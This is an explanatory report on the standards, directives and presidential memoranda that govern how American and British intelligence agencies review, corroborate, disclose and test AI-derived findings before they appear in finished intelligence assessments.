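# Intelligence community rules for using AI-derived judgments in finished analysis

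## How finished intelligence is made and where AI enters

Finished intelligence is an assessment that an intelligence service writes for presidents, ministers, military commanders and other decision-makers. It draws on raw intelligence, such as intercepted phone calls, satellite photographs and agents' accounts of meetings. Agencies have long used machine learning to sort and label this raw material. More recently they have adopted large language models, AI systems that read and write text and can also summarise reports and draft parts of the assessment. American and British authorities have published standards, policies and research relevant to how far an assessment may rely on AI output and what an analyst must do before using it.

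An AI-derived finding is a claim, score, summary or judgment that a machine-learning system produced in whole or in part. It raises a problem of trust because the people who read assessments usually cannot check them. In *AI and Expertise*, a September 2026 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Martin calls intelligence a delegation of decision-makers' "senses and sense-making". A military planner cannot go and watch an enemy's missile systems, so a satellite photographs them and an analyst works out what the photographs mean. If the analyst hands part of that work to a model, the planner is relying on the model as well as the analyst, and any error the analyst misses will appear in the assessment in the analyst's own words.

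### From collection to the finished product

The CIA describes five steps in *The intelligence cycle*: planning and direction, collection, processing, analysis and production, and dissemination. Suppose a president wants to know whether a foreign state is about to test a new missile. Managers turn the question into requirements, such as which sites to photograph and whose communications to intercept. Collectors gather the material, and processing makes it usable. According to the official guide *How the IC Works*, processing includes handling imagery, decoding messages, translating broadcasts and putting agents' reports into a form that others can understand. Analysts then evaluate the processed material, add context and write the product, which goes to the president and others who need it.

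Finished analysis is usually all-source, meaning it weighs every available kind of reporting on a question together. For example, photographs might show fuel trucks at a launch pad while an agent reports that the engine failed its last trial. An analyst who saw only the photographs would probably predict a test.

In the United States, 18 agencies share the work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates them and sets their common policy. The WMD Commission's 2005 report on American intelligence about weapons of mass destruction described the CIA as the provider of all-source analysis for policymakers, defence planners, law enforcement and the military services. The Defense Intelligence Agency does the same for foreign military matters. ODNI is responsible for the President's Daily Brief, which carries the most important intelligence to the president. Congressional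 Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* places the brief in the same division as the National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range estimates. The CIA has long supported the brief with staff and premises. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of ODNI, began moving the brief's staff and the council into ODNI buildings, according to PBS News' *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials*.

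President Trump has since cut ODNI back, as Michigan Public's *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (2026) reports. By November 2026 a new director, Jay Clayton, was asking some dismissed employees to return, according to NBC News reporting in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). The office's size matters for analysis because ODNI periodically reviews finished products from all the agencies against common standards.

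Finished intelligence has few readers. The president has access to everything the agencies collect and produce, and the vice president and some cabinet members see more of it than Congress does. Congress generally gets finished intelligence as a matter of routine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress as a Consumer of Intelligence Information* (2009).

Britain separates collection from assessment more sharply. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) and the Security Service (MI5) collect and report intelligence. Assessment bodies then write the all-source product. The main one, the Joint Intelligence Organisation, supports the Joint Intelligence Committee, a group of senior officials that agrees the most important assessments. Readers include the ministers who attend the National Security Council, such as the prime minister and the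 foreign and defence secretaries, and the senior civil servants who advise them. They may use an assessment to decide on military action, a diplomatic response or emergency measures at home.

The fullest public account of how AI fits into the British system is *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study that the Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ commissioned from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. It is based on interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, and on an exercise with 16 senior officials. It covers "AI-enriched intelligence", its term for insights that come partly or wholly from machine learning or generative AI. Its recommendations do not bind any agency.

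### The points of entry

AI can enter the process while an agency is collecting material or while analysts are working through it. Hughes and colleagues write that in both cases, all-source analysts are responsible for comparing the result with everything else they have on the question and passing on its limitations. But a result from the collection stage may look like any other report when it reaches them.

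The officials whom Hughes and colleagues interviewed wanted AI mainly for triage, because time pressure forces analysts to read only the sources that look most relevant. They also saw uses in summarising long texts, spotting abnormal reporting from a source, forecasting, and arguing against a draft. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2019 Deloitte study, which estimated that AI help with tasks such as transcription and research would save each all-source analyst more than 45 working days a year. The estimate comes from a consultancy and predates current language models, so it shows little beyond why agencies were interested.

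The table sets out six such tasks, with invented examples from weapons intelligence.

| Task | Example | A likely error | What an analyst can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Ranking 10,000 intercepts by their relevance to a missile programme | The important call stays near the bottom | A sample of the low-ranked calls |
| Translation | Turning an engineer's call into English | A technical word gets its civilian meaning | The recording, with a linguist |
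| Classification of images or text | Labelling a vehicle in a photograph as a missile launcher | The vehicle is a decoy or a crane | The photograph |
| Summarising | Reducing 40 reports to a page | The page omits a warning that one source was guessing | The 40 reports |
| Drafting | Writing the main judgment of an assessment | The wording is firmer than the evidence | The reports behind the draft |
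| Forecasting | Giving a 70 per cent chance of a test within a month | The past pattern no longer holds | The model's record on earlier forecasts |

These tasks often run in sequence, so an error in one can affect the next. A bad translation can lower a call's relevance score, and a summariser that works only from high-scoring calls will then leave that call out. The analyst reading the summary sees no sign that anything is missing. Hughes and colleagues warn that when one model works on data that another produced, errors can accumulate or interact in unforeseen ways.

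A summary and a causal judgment carry different risks. A summary describes documents, so an analyst who doubts it can open them. Its main risk is omission, which can go unnoticed if nobody checks the documents. Triage has the same weakness on a larger scale. Hughes and colleagues compare it to searching one haystack repeatedly while the rest of the field goes unexamined.

A causal judgment is a claim about why something happened, and in intelligence that often means somebody's reasons. Suppose a state has moved its launchers out of their garages. It may expect an attack, or it may be holding its annual exercise. The same photographs fit both explanations, and no document in the file shows which is right. The choice depends on knowledge of the country and its leaders, on what else should be visible if one explanation were true, and on assumptions that the analyst needs to state. A language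 model can write a fluent case for either explanation, so the analyst can't use fluency to judge which is right.

The senior officials in the British exercise made a similar distinction, trusting AI more to identify events than to determine their causes. The researchers gave them a simulated election-security crisis and fictitious outputs from a technically plausible classifier. The officials would let an AI-derived finding start an investigation, but would not take high-stakes action on that finding alone. The exercise was small, the participants knew that researchers were watching, and it took place in January 2024, several generations of models ago. It also measured what officials were willing to trust, which may differ from what the systems get right. Still, the distinction would matter even with better models, because a reader can check a summary against the original documents but has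 no equivalent way to check a conclusion about motive.

### What the agencies have said about their own use

By 2024, thousands of analysts were using a CIA generative AI application for open-source material, meaning public or commercially available information, according to Fortune (2024). The agency has since made plans to use AI in writing assessments. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, described these plans on 9 April 2026 at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and would put AI "coworkers" into its analytic platforms to help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. He also said that officers would manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

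Ellis also promised that the coworker "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That is hard to reconcile with having it draft key judgments, the main conclusions of an assessment, because the first draft of a conclusion influences what the next person considers. Hughes and colleagues list this risk as anchoring bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information one receives.

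Ellis's most quoted disclosure was that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, but accounts differ on how much humans were involved. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes no human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, calls the report fully autonomous. The event's host, in SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, calls it "AI-assisted". The type of report is also unclear. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026) links it to the Directorate of Operations, which runs agents and issues raw reporting. This is a weak source, but if it is right, the report was not finished intelligence. The episode is therefore poor evidence that any assessment has reached a decision-maker without an analyst's judgment. The Decoder adds that the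 300 projects covered areas such as data processing and translation, which come well before the final assessment.

In a speech on 30 June 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe said the agency will "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go", because no approach is free of risk (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, 2026). He also said that good intelligence requires good judgment and that "only people can decide which path to follow". The National Security Agency, the American counterpart of GCHQ, is also reorganising. Collins (2026) reports in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* that it plans a mission centre devoted to AI, which is due to start work in October 2026 and reach full capacity in January 2027.

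Some people with CIA backgrounds want a larger role for AI. Schlickenmaier, a former senior analyst, argues in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that American intelligence could become obsolete unless it changes its methods. Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) call for research programmes now in *Emergent Intelligence*, though they acknowledge that their ideas depend on substantial advances in how AI combines large and varied datasets. These are personal views and not agency policy.

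The chair of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee and the director of GCHQ made a milder version of the case in their April 2024 foreword to the Turing study. They wrote that AI was nothing new to either community, and that without it analysts "risk drowning in data". They added that questions of bias, robustness and source validation apply to AI systems as they do to older sources.

### Standards that predate AI

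Both countries already had rules for finished analysis, and those rules contain no exception for work done by machines. The American rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). It replaced a 2007 version, and later amendments include a requirement for annual analyst training in the standards. The directive does not mention AI. It applies to every analytic product of every agency, in a way that suits the product's purpose, sources, deadline and readers.

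Directive 203 has five general standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political consideration, timely, based on all available sources of intelligence, and consistent with nine standards of tradecraft. Under those nine, analysts should:

1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods;
2. express and explain the uncertainty in their major judgments;
3. distinguish the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments;
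4. analyse alternative explanations;
5. show why the matter is relevant to the reader and what it implies;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how their judgments have changed or stayed the same;
8. make accurate judgments;
9. use visual information where it helps.

Several of these standards apply to AI-derived findings. The first, on describing sources and methods, already covers a model that labels photographs, because the model is part of the method behind a judgment. It also refers analysts to Directive 206, the rule on citing sources. The second requires analysts to explain both likelihood, which is how probable an event is, and confidence, which is how well founded the judgment is. The third, on separating reported information from judgment, can be hard to meet with a language model, because a generated summary can combine a reported fact and an inference in one sentence. ODNI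 did not issue a separate policy on AI, Directive 505, until January 2025.

The British standards grew out of a failure in weapons intelligence. In 2004 Lord Butler reviewed the intelligence on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, which had helped take Britain to war the year before. Hughes and colleagues summarise the review as finding that several key judgments of the Joint Intelligence Committee did not properly reflect the limits of the intelligence behind them. Butler wanted assessments to draw on a wide range of information, make the reliability of sources clear, separate fact from interpretation and speculation, and come from a culture in which people challenge one another. Sir John Chilcot's wider inquiry into the war, published in 2016, also addressed the people who use assessments. It concluded that decision-makers must debate serious choices collectively and understand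 how robust the evidence is.

The British government created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) in response to the Butler Review. Under the PHIA's Common Analytical Standards, which now apply across the country's assessment community, all analysis should be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely.

AI can help analysts meet some of these standards while making others harder to meet. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI demonstrably yields insights that other methods cannot, an analyst who declines to use it falls short of being comprehensive. Yet a model whose workings nobody can follow makes the analysis harder to audit, and checking its output by hand can use up the time it saved. Their argument also covers only tools that have been shown to add something, so it does not oblige analysts to use an untested model.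 The Iraq case shows what can happen when a conclusion is passed on without its caveats.

### Human review, corroboration and disclosure

Published rules and research return to three demands on an AI-derived finding before it reaches a decision-maker.

In human review, a person with the relevant knowledge examines a finding and the material behind it, and has the authority to correct or reject the finding. If a model labels a vehicle in a photograph as a missile launcher, review requires an imagery analyst to look at the photograph and decide whether the label is right before approving it.

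Corroboration means support from a source whose errors are independent of the first source's. An agent who saw launchers arrive at the base corroborates the label on the photograph. A second model that examines the same photograph adds much less, because a good decoy can fool both models.

Disclosure means telling readers that AI contributed to a finding and, where it matters, how much of the judgment depends on it. In the launcher case, a sentence in the minister's paper could state that a model first identified the vehicle in satellite imagery, that an analyst then examined the image and agreed, and that the judgment about a coming test would be weaker without that identification.

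## Which American and British rules are in force

How firmly each of these rules binds an analyst depends on who issued it. In the United States, an act of Congress outranks the rest. A presidential memorandum binds the agencies that answer to the president, but a later president can withdraw it. ODNI directives bind the intelligence agencies within the limits that Congress and the president set. Guidance ranks below these directives and is not binding.

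By early December 2026, President Trump had withdrawn the most detailed American rules on AI, the 2024 memorandum and its governance framework, and the government had not published the policy due to replace them. Directive 505, the intelligence agencies' own AI policy, probably still applied, though several of its clauses refer to documents no longer in force. Britain has published no comparable AI policy for its analysts, who work under general standards.

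| Date | American instrument | Issuer | Scope | Legal force | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Directive 203 | ODNI | All analytic products | Binds the agencies | In force |
| July 2020 | 2020 principles and framework | ODNI | Agency staff who buy, build or use AI | Guidance | Current, with support from statute and Directive 505 |
| December 2022 | 50 U.S.C. 3334m | Congress | The Director of National Intelligence | Statute | In force |
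| 24 October 2024 | 2024 memorandum | President Biden | National security agencies | Presidential order | Rescinded on 5 June 2026 |
| 24 October 2024 | 2024 governance framework | White House | AI in national security systems | Binding through the memorandum | Rescinded with it |
| 17 January 2025 | Directive 505, with a later technical amendment | ODNI | AI that the intelligence agencies develop, buy or use, with exceptions | Binds the agencies | Probably in force, with gaps |
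| 3 April 2025 | M-25-21 | Office of Management and Budget | Federal AI outside national security systems | Binds civilian agencies | A model for the missing policy |
| 5 June 2026 | 2026 memorandum | President Trump | National security agencies | Presidential order | In force |
| Due 3 September 2026 | New governance policy | Committee on National Security Systems and the budget office | AI in national security systems | Binding once issued | No public text |

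### The 2020 documents and the statute

Under the six principles of 2020, agencies should use AI lawfully, openly and objectively, keep people at the centre of it, protect it from attack and draw on current science. The framework turns these principles into questions for anyone who buys, builds or uses a system. A team planning to find missile launchers with a model would ask, for example, what harm a wrong label could do and when a person has to decide. ODNI described the framework as "not a checklist", and it sets no passing answer to any question, so a team could work through all of it and still deploy a poor model without breaking a rule.

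Congress gave these documents more weight in December 2022. A provision of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023, now at 50 U.S.C. 3334m, requires the Director of National Intelligence to keep the agencies' AI policies consistent with ODNI's ethics guidance. The duty falls on the director, so an analyst who ignores the guidance does not violate the statute. ODNI can rewrite the guidance, but while it stands, a director who issued an AI policy inconsistent with it would have a legal problem.

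Directive 505 provides a second link by requiring each agency to develop safeguards for civil liberties and privacy in its AI, including adherence to the 2020 principles and framework or their successors. Neither link depends on the 2024 memorandum, so its withdrawal did not change the status of the 2020 texts, which are the oldest and least binding American texts on AI.

### The 2024 memorandum and its framework

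President Biden signed the memorandum on 24 October 2024. It called for a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which contained the working rules. These rules covered AI in national security systems, the computer systems agencies use for intelligence, military command, weapons and classified work.

The framework prohibited some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and listed the minimum practices agencies had to follow to manage the risks, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group.

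A use was high-impact if the AI's output would be a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks, for instance to national security or human rights. A model that labeled launchers would probably have met that test if its labels might help a president decide whether to strike a base, but a model that sorted press cuttings would not. Many uses in finished analysis are harder to classify, because an analyst who asks a model for a summary often can't know what a president will later do with the assessment.

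One of the prohibitions barred agencies from issuing finished intelligence that was based solely on AI output unless they gave readers enough warning to recognise that it was.

### Directive 505

Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed Directive 505 on 17 January 2025, three days before President Biden left office. The directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers AI that the intelligence agencies develop, acquire or use, and AI that others use on their behalf. It is the only public, binding American AI policy written specifically for those agencies.

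Much of the directive assigns responsibility for AI. A chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community sets common practices, and each agency appoints its own chief AI officer, who oversees its systems from adoption to retirement. These officers meet in a council. ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer helps write the guidance and reports to the director at least once a year.

The directive has three exceptions. Most of its clauses do not apply to AI that anyone can use free of charge, provided that the agency uses it on the same terms as the public, has not modified it and follows other applicable law. This exception matters for analysts because it would cover asking a free public chatbot to summarise foreign news reports. The other exceptions cover trials of a product before purchase, and AI that a parent department supplies for purposes other than intelligence and does not run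 on intelligence networks. The Treasury's intelligence office could use the department's ordinary AI tool for payroll, for example, without applying Directive 505.

Agencies could also waive the strictest rules, the minimum practices, if they reported each waiver to the community's chief AI officer, normally within three days. Directive 505 did not require that officer to approve waivers in advance. So even before June 2026, agencies had not always applied the binding safeguards.

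ODNI later made a technical amendment to reflect executive orders that President Trump signed on 20 January 2025. Compared with the version that Haines signed, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence*, the amended text omits the roles of the community's chief of diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility but keeps the same clauses on analysts' responsibility, notice to recipients and the rejection of AI findings.

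In March 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the US government's classification system, issued guidance on using AI with classified and other controlled information (ISOO 2026). This guidance does little to settle whether a finding belongs in an assessment, because a model used in full compliance with secrecy rules can still mistake a crane for a missile launcher.

### What the 2026 memorandum changed

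President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It applies to the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role, and it "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance".

The new policy has four headings. Under adoption, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models without delay. Adaptation means preferring commercial or open-source systems where they suit the task. Assurance requires systems to work reliably, including in unfamiliar conditions, and to remain open to human correction, and it requires testing to confirm this. Accountability keeps commanders, directors and agency heads responsible for respecting civil liberties and the law, and bars the use of AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance.

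Under the assurance heading, agencies must ensure that no company can disable a system or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. This could help analysts directly, because a model may label the same photograph of a base differently after an update, and an analyst comparing the two labels could mistake the difference for activity there. The White House was concerned about a supplier cutting off a system during a conflict, but the clause covers both cases.

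The memorandum contains almost nothing about the content of finished intelligence. It does not require analysts to examine a model's finding, look for corroboration or tell readers that AI contributed, but it leaves room for such requirements in the policies that were to follow.

Small Wars Journal (2026) lists four tasks that the memorandum made due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026: a revised directive on autonomous weapons, action on contracts with suppliers that repeatedly defy the policy, the new governance policy, and a classified annex. Other work, including common methods for testing AI, was due within 120 days, by 3 October. Once the new guidance is out, each agency head must update the agency's policies to match it and then review them every year. The memorandum sets no deadline for the first update.

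### What remains of Directive 505

The memorandum does not define "and associated guidance." The phrase plainly covers the 2024 governance framework, which existed to carry out the 2024 memorandum. It is less clear whether it also covers Directive 505. ODNI wrote in the directive that it advances the goals of both 2024 texts, and an official who wanted to eliminate the directive could cite that sentence.

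The directive probably survived. Its stated authority comes from the National Security Act of 1947, the 2023 authorization act and Executive Order 12333, the standing presidential order on intelligence, and not from the 2024 memorandum. The White House also told agency heads to update their existing policies after the new guidance appeared, which would make little sense if those policies had already lapsed on 5 June. The 2026 memorandum also preserves the authority that law gives agency heads, including the director's power to issue directives.

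ODNI's earlier practice supports the same conclusion. The amended Directive 505 still mentions Executive Order 14110, President Biden's general order on AI, in a passage about chief AI officers. President Trump had revoked that order on 20 January 2025, through one of the orders that prompted the amendment. ODNI evidently did not think that a reference to a revoked order invalidated the rest of the directive.

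A directive that is still in force can contain clauses that no longer work. The table separates the clauses that rely on the 2024 texts from those that stand alone.

| Clause of Directive 505 | Duty | Tie to the 2024 texts | Probable effect of the rescission |
|---|---|---|---|
| D.3.e and E.2.g | Agencies assess the impact of their AI | Assessments must be consistent with both 2024 texts and with guidance from ODNI's privacy officer | The duty remains, with only the privacy officer's guidance to define it |
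| D.5.b | The chief AI officer sets a common risk framework | It must include the 2024 restrictions and minimum practices | The duty remains, but its required content is in doubt |
| D.5.b(2) and (3) | Agencies report waivers and keep lists of restricted uses | Both depend on the restrictions and minimum practices | They work only where ODNI has rules of its own |
| D.3.d | Agencies adhere to the 2020 principles and framework | None | No change |
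| D.4 | Agencies audit their AI and respond to wrong outputs | None | No change |
| D.6.a | Staff remain responsible for analysis that uses AI | None | No change |
| D.6.b | Recipients learn when AI produced or substantially influenced data, with exceptions | None | No change |
| D.6.b(2) | Staff can review, challenge and reject AI findings | None | No change |
| D.7.c | AI must allow staff to follow Directives 203 and 206 | None | No change |

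The risk framework in D.5.b is the hardest case. The directive requires it to incorporate, at a minimum, the restrictions and practices "established in" the 2024 texts. A lawyer could argue that this wording fixed the framework's content in January 2025, so the old restrictions remain in force as ODNI policy. Another could argue that ODNI meant to follow whatever rules the president had in place, so withdrawing the 2024 rules left nothing to incorporate. The second argument is probably stronger, because the White House withdrew guidance associated with the 2024 memorandum, and a copy of the withdrawn rules fits that description well.

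ODNI could avoid the dispute simply by adopting the useful parts of the 2024 framework on its own authority, as long as they did not conflict with the new presidential policy. Directive 505 lets the community's chief AI officer add restrictions and minimum practices after consulting the council. The ban on unlabelled analysis that rests solely on AI would be easy to adopt, since nothing in the 2026 memorandum conflicts with it.

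Doubt about D.5.b also affects free public tools, because that provision is the only part of Directive 505 that ODNI applied to them. If it has lost its content, the directive provides almost no safeguards when an analyst uses a free chatbot on public material. Directive 203 still covers whatever the analyst writes, because it applies to the product regardless of the tools used.

On 4 June 2026, an agency using a model to find launchers at a foreign missile base, for example, had to decide whether this was a high-impact use and, if so, apply the minimum practices or report a waiver. On 6 June, no presidential text required that step. The analyst was still responsible for the judgment and could still reject the model's label, and the agency still had to tell recipients about AI-produced data unless an exception applied. The rescission thus mainly removed requirements to check a system before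 relying on it, and left the duties that apply to a particular finding largely intact.

A court is unlikely to settle these questions because the 2026 memorandum, like most documents of its kind, creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. In practice, the answer is up to ODNI's lawyers. ODNI could also end the uncertainty by revising Directive 505, which would override this reading of the 2025 text.

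### The replacement policy and M-25-21

The White House gave the job of replacing the 2024 rules to the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security policy for those systems, and the Office of Management and Budget, which directs how federal agencies run. They had to consult the heads of the relevant intelligence agencies.

By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, there was no public sign of the governance policy or the classified annex. The work may still have been finished on time, since the annex is meant to be secret and officials could have circulated the policy inside the government without publishing it. But outsiders cannot check how much human oversight the new policy requires, which is the most important question for this report.

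The best available clue is OMB memorandum M-25-21, because the White House asked for as much consistency with it as was appropriate. OMB issued it on 3 April 2025 for federal AI outside national security systems, replacing a Biden-era memorandum on the same subject. It kept the idea of high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on, for example, people's rights, public safety or critical infrastructure. For those uses, agencies must test the system, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver.

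If the new policy closely followed the civilian memorandum, M-25-21, much of the structure of the 2024 framework would return under another name, but it might fit intelligence analysis badly. The memorandum is mostly about decisions that affect members of the public, such as whether a person receives a benefit, and it provides for appeals by the people affected. A foreign general would not use an appeals process to correct a model's misidentification of his missile launcher. An assessment of his missiles may also reach a decision-maker long before anyone knows which decision it will support. The new policy would have to define when such an assessment counts as high-impact, and M-25-21 gives little guidance on this.

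### The argument over speed and safeguards

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) contends that the 2024 memorandum burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dangerous dependence on single suppliers. The 2026 memorandum adds that foreign competitors are adopting AI with little regard for oversight or civil liberties. It is meant to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff.

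There is a serious case for faster approval, because delay can reduce accuracy. A linguist might have to keep using an old translation model that confuses rocket fuel with heating oil when a much better one is on the market. The administration's claim of undue bureaucracy may be right, but it has not published the evidence. Neither White House document gives an example of a useful system that the 2024 rules delayed, or estimates how long reviews under those rules took.

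EPIC objects that nothing replaced the concrete safeguards. It argues that the new memorandum promises respect for rights and privacy without telling agencies how to provide it, and that the memorandum's references to the privacy of American citizens leave out noncitizens whom the law also protects. The texts support the first point. The 2024 framework listed prohibited uses and minimum practices, while the 2026 memorandum has only a few broad prohibitions and general duties to test. But EPIC published its criticism on 9 June, four days after the signing and almost three months before the replacement policy was due. It also did not discuss Directive 505, which preserves some of the duties most relevant to analysts.

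Nguyen and Horowitz, fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, were less critical in their separate assessments in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, largely approves of the memorandum. He reads it as requiring both speed and safeguards, with the government building its own means of testing the models it buys. He wants Congress to turn the memorandum's main protections into law and to pay for independent evaluation.

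Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees "more continuity than change" in the substance. He agrees with the administration that humans must remain responsible for military AI, and notes that the Biden memorandum took the same view. But he questions whether this White House, given its broad view of executive power, will carry out a policy built on accountability and the rule of law. His point about continuity applies less well to procedure than to principles, because agencies once had a list of minimum practices and now have, at least in public, a statement of who is accountable.

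The White House presents accountability as a chain that runs from the public through the president to the warfighter. An agency head who must answer for a bad assessment has a reason to prevent one. But the chain works only when somebody discovers the error, and errors about a closed country's weapons can stay hidden for years. It also provides no rule on whether an imagery analyst should check the photograph before passing on the label, so that rule has to come from Directive 505, Directive 203 or the agency.

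Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes the memorandum as part of a more cautious turn, citing its requirement for rigorous testing and its limits on surveillance. This description and EPIC's can both be true, because Klare compares the memorandum with the Trump administration's 2025 statements, which stressed deregulation, whereas EPIC compares it with the framework it replaced. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* welcomes the updated policies and the plans to recruit technical staff. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*, Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush was leaving Americans exposed.

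Congress could settle more by legislating than by holding a hearing. The intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence act, six months before the rescission. The next opportunity was the legislation for fiscal year 2027, and Nguyen urged lawmakers to use the defence and intelligence bills to write the memorandum's assurance and accountability provisions into statute. Such a statute would remain in force after a change of president. It would help finished analysis only if Congress also addressed what analysts must do with a model's output, which is not on Nguyen's list.

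### Britain

British law binds the intelligence agencies when they collect and handle data. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 governs interception and the use of large personal datasets. Part 4 of the Data Protection Act 2018 restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing of that person's data. These laws may determine whether GCHQ can run a model over a set of intercepts, but they don't cover how much weight an analyst should give the result in a paper about a foreign missile programme.

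British analysts rely on the PHIA's Common Analytical Standards, whether or not AI is involved. These are professional standards without the force of statute, though a manager can send back a draft that falls short of them. The Ministry of Defence went further in November 2024 by publishing JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that its own staff, including intelligence analysts, must follow. JSP 936 covers AI across defence, from logistics to weapons, so its subject is broader than Directive 505's, but it binds fewer intelligence bodies.

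Other British texts are only advisory. The government's *AI Playbook* of February 2025, which covers government in general, advises public servants to keep meaningful human control at the right stages. The fullest advice on finished intelligence is still the 2024 Turing study, in which Hughes and colleagues recommended that the PHIA write guidance on communicating uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence, with standard wording for a model's limitations and a threshold for telling readers about its use. They also proposed training for analysts and decision-makers, optional expert briefings before high-stakes meetings, and a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in assessment.

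Powerful bodies commissioned the study, but that does not mean they have adopted its recommendations. It is not publicly clear whether the PHIA has issued the guidance, which it could circulate within government without publishing. Without it, a British analyst has to decide when to mention a model in a minister's paper using standards that call for analysis to be clear and auditable, and two careful analysts could reach different answers.

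## Tests and records required before a model is used

The 2024 governance framework gave American agencies until 22 April 2025 to begin assessing and testing any AI system they put to a high-impact use. The requirement ended with the framework on 5 June 2026, just over thirteen months later.

### When a use was high-impact

In the framework, the White House listed activities that it presumed to be high-impact, including using AI as "a sole means of producing and disseminating finished intelligence analysis". A use outside the list still counted as high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a risky decision. Agencies had to check every existing and planned use against this definition.

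The framework's sole-means threshold applied when AI was the only means of both producing and disseminating a report. For example, a report on whether a foreign state had moved missiles to a new base would have met the threshold if a model read the images and intercepts, wrote the assessment and sent it to readers with no analyst involved. The subject made no difference, so an automated note on harvests would also have qualified. But if a manager pressed "send" on a report that a model had written alone, a lawyer could argue that AI was no longer the sole means of doing both. The framework contained no definition that ruled out this reading, even though it would have defeated the purpose of the category, since pressing a button adds no analysis.

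A lightly edited draft is harder to classify. An analyst might fix the grammar, soften "will" to "will probably" and sign the result. Because a person changed the text, AI is not literally the sole means of production. If the assessment bore on something like an air strike, the principal-basis threshold would usually still cover the draft, because the president would still be reading the model's reasoning. On a low-stakes subject, the same edits could take the report outside both thresholds, so the agency might not have to test the model at all.

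An AI summary that feeds a human judgment did not meet the framework's sole-means threshold. Whether it met the principal-basis threshold depends on how much the judgment relies on the summary. An analyst who reads a summary of 40 reports, opens the important ones and compares them with photographs could probably reach the same judgment without the summary. If the analyst reads nothing else, the summary is a principal basis for the judgment. The framework required only "a" principal basis, so other evidence in the file would not have disqualified the summary.

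Agencies often had to classify a use before anyone knew which decision it would support. Department heads could add their own high-impact categories and had to publish unclassified lists of them. The White House encouraged but did not require agencies to apply the safeguards to lower-impact uses.

### The safeguards

Before using a model to find missile launchers in satellite images for assessments that might inform a strike, an agency had to write a risk and impact assessment. This set out the model's purpose, its expected benefits and how it could fail, such as by mistaking cranes for launchers or missing launchers under netting. The agency also had to show that AI suited the task better than alternatives such as hiring more imagery analysts. It was not to use the model unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks.

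The agency also had to assess where the training images came from, whether their source was reliable, and whether they reflected the conditions in which the model would be used. A model trained on photographs of desert bases might fail on photographs of snowy ones. If a supplier would not hand over its training data, the agency had to obtain a sufficient description of it. Much of this duty applied only "to the extent practicable". If a commercial language model was trained on much of the public internet, the description may be too general to show what the model learned about one country's missiles.

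The agency then had to test the model in a realistic context. The launcher model had to work on images of the quality that analysts actually receive, including those with bad weather and decoys, so a high score on a supplier's benchmark would not have been enough. The White House suggested pilots and limited releases as the final stage. If testing did not confirm that the model worked as intended, the agency was not to use it.

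Where practicable, a reviewer who had not helped to build the system also had to evaluate it for its planned use and give the results to the agency's AI governance board. This reviewer could be the agency's own chief AI officer, who normally chaired that board, granted waivers and was responsible for removing barriers to AI adoption. Such an officer would understand the system but would also have reasons to approve it, which limited the reviewer's independence.

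Once the model was in use, the agency had to keep testing it, share the results with its operators, and train them to understand the system's limits and avoid relying on it too much. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found machine-learning models got worse over time in 91 per cent of cases, as new data drifted away from the data used to train them. The study predates today's language models, but the launcher model would have the same problem once an army repainted its vehicles or bought new ones.

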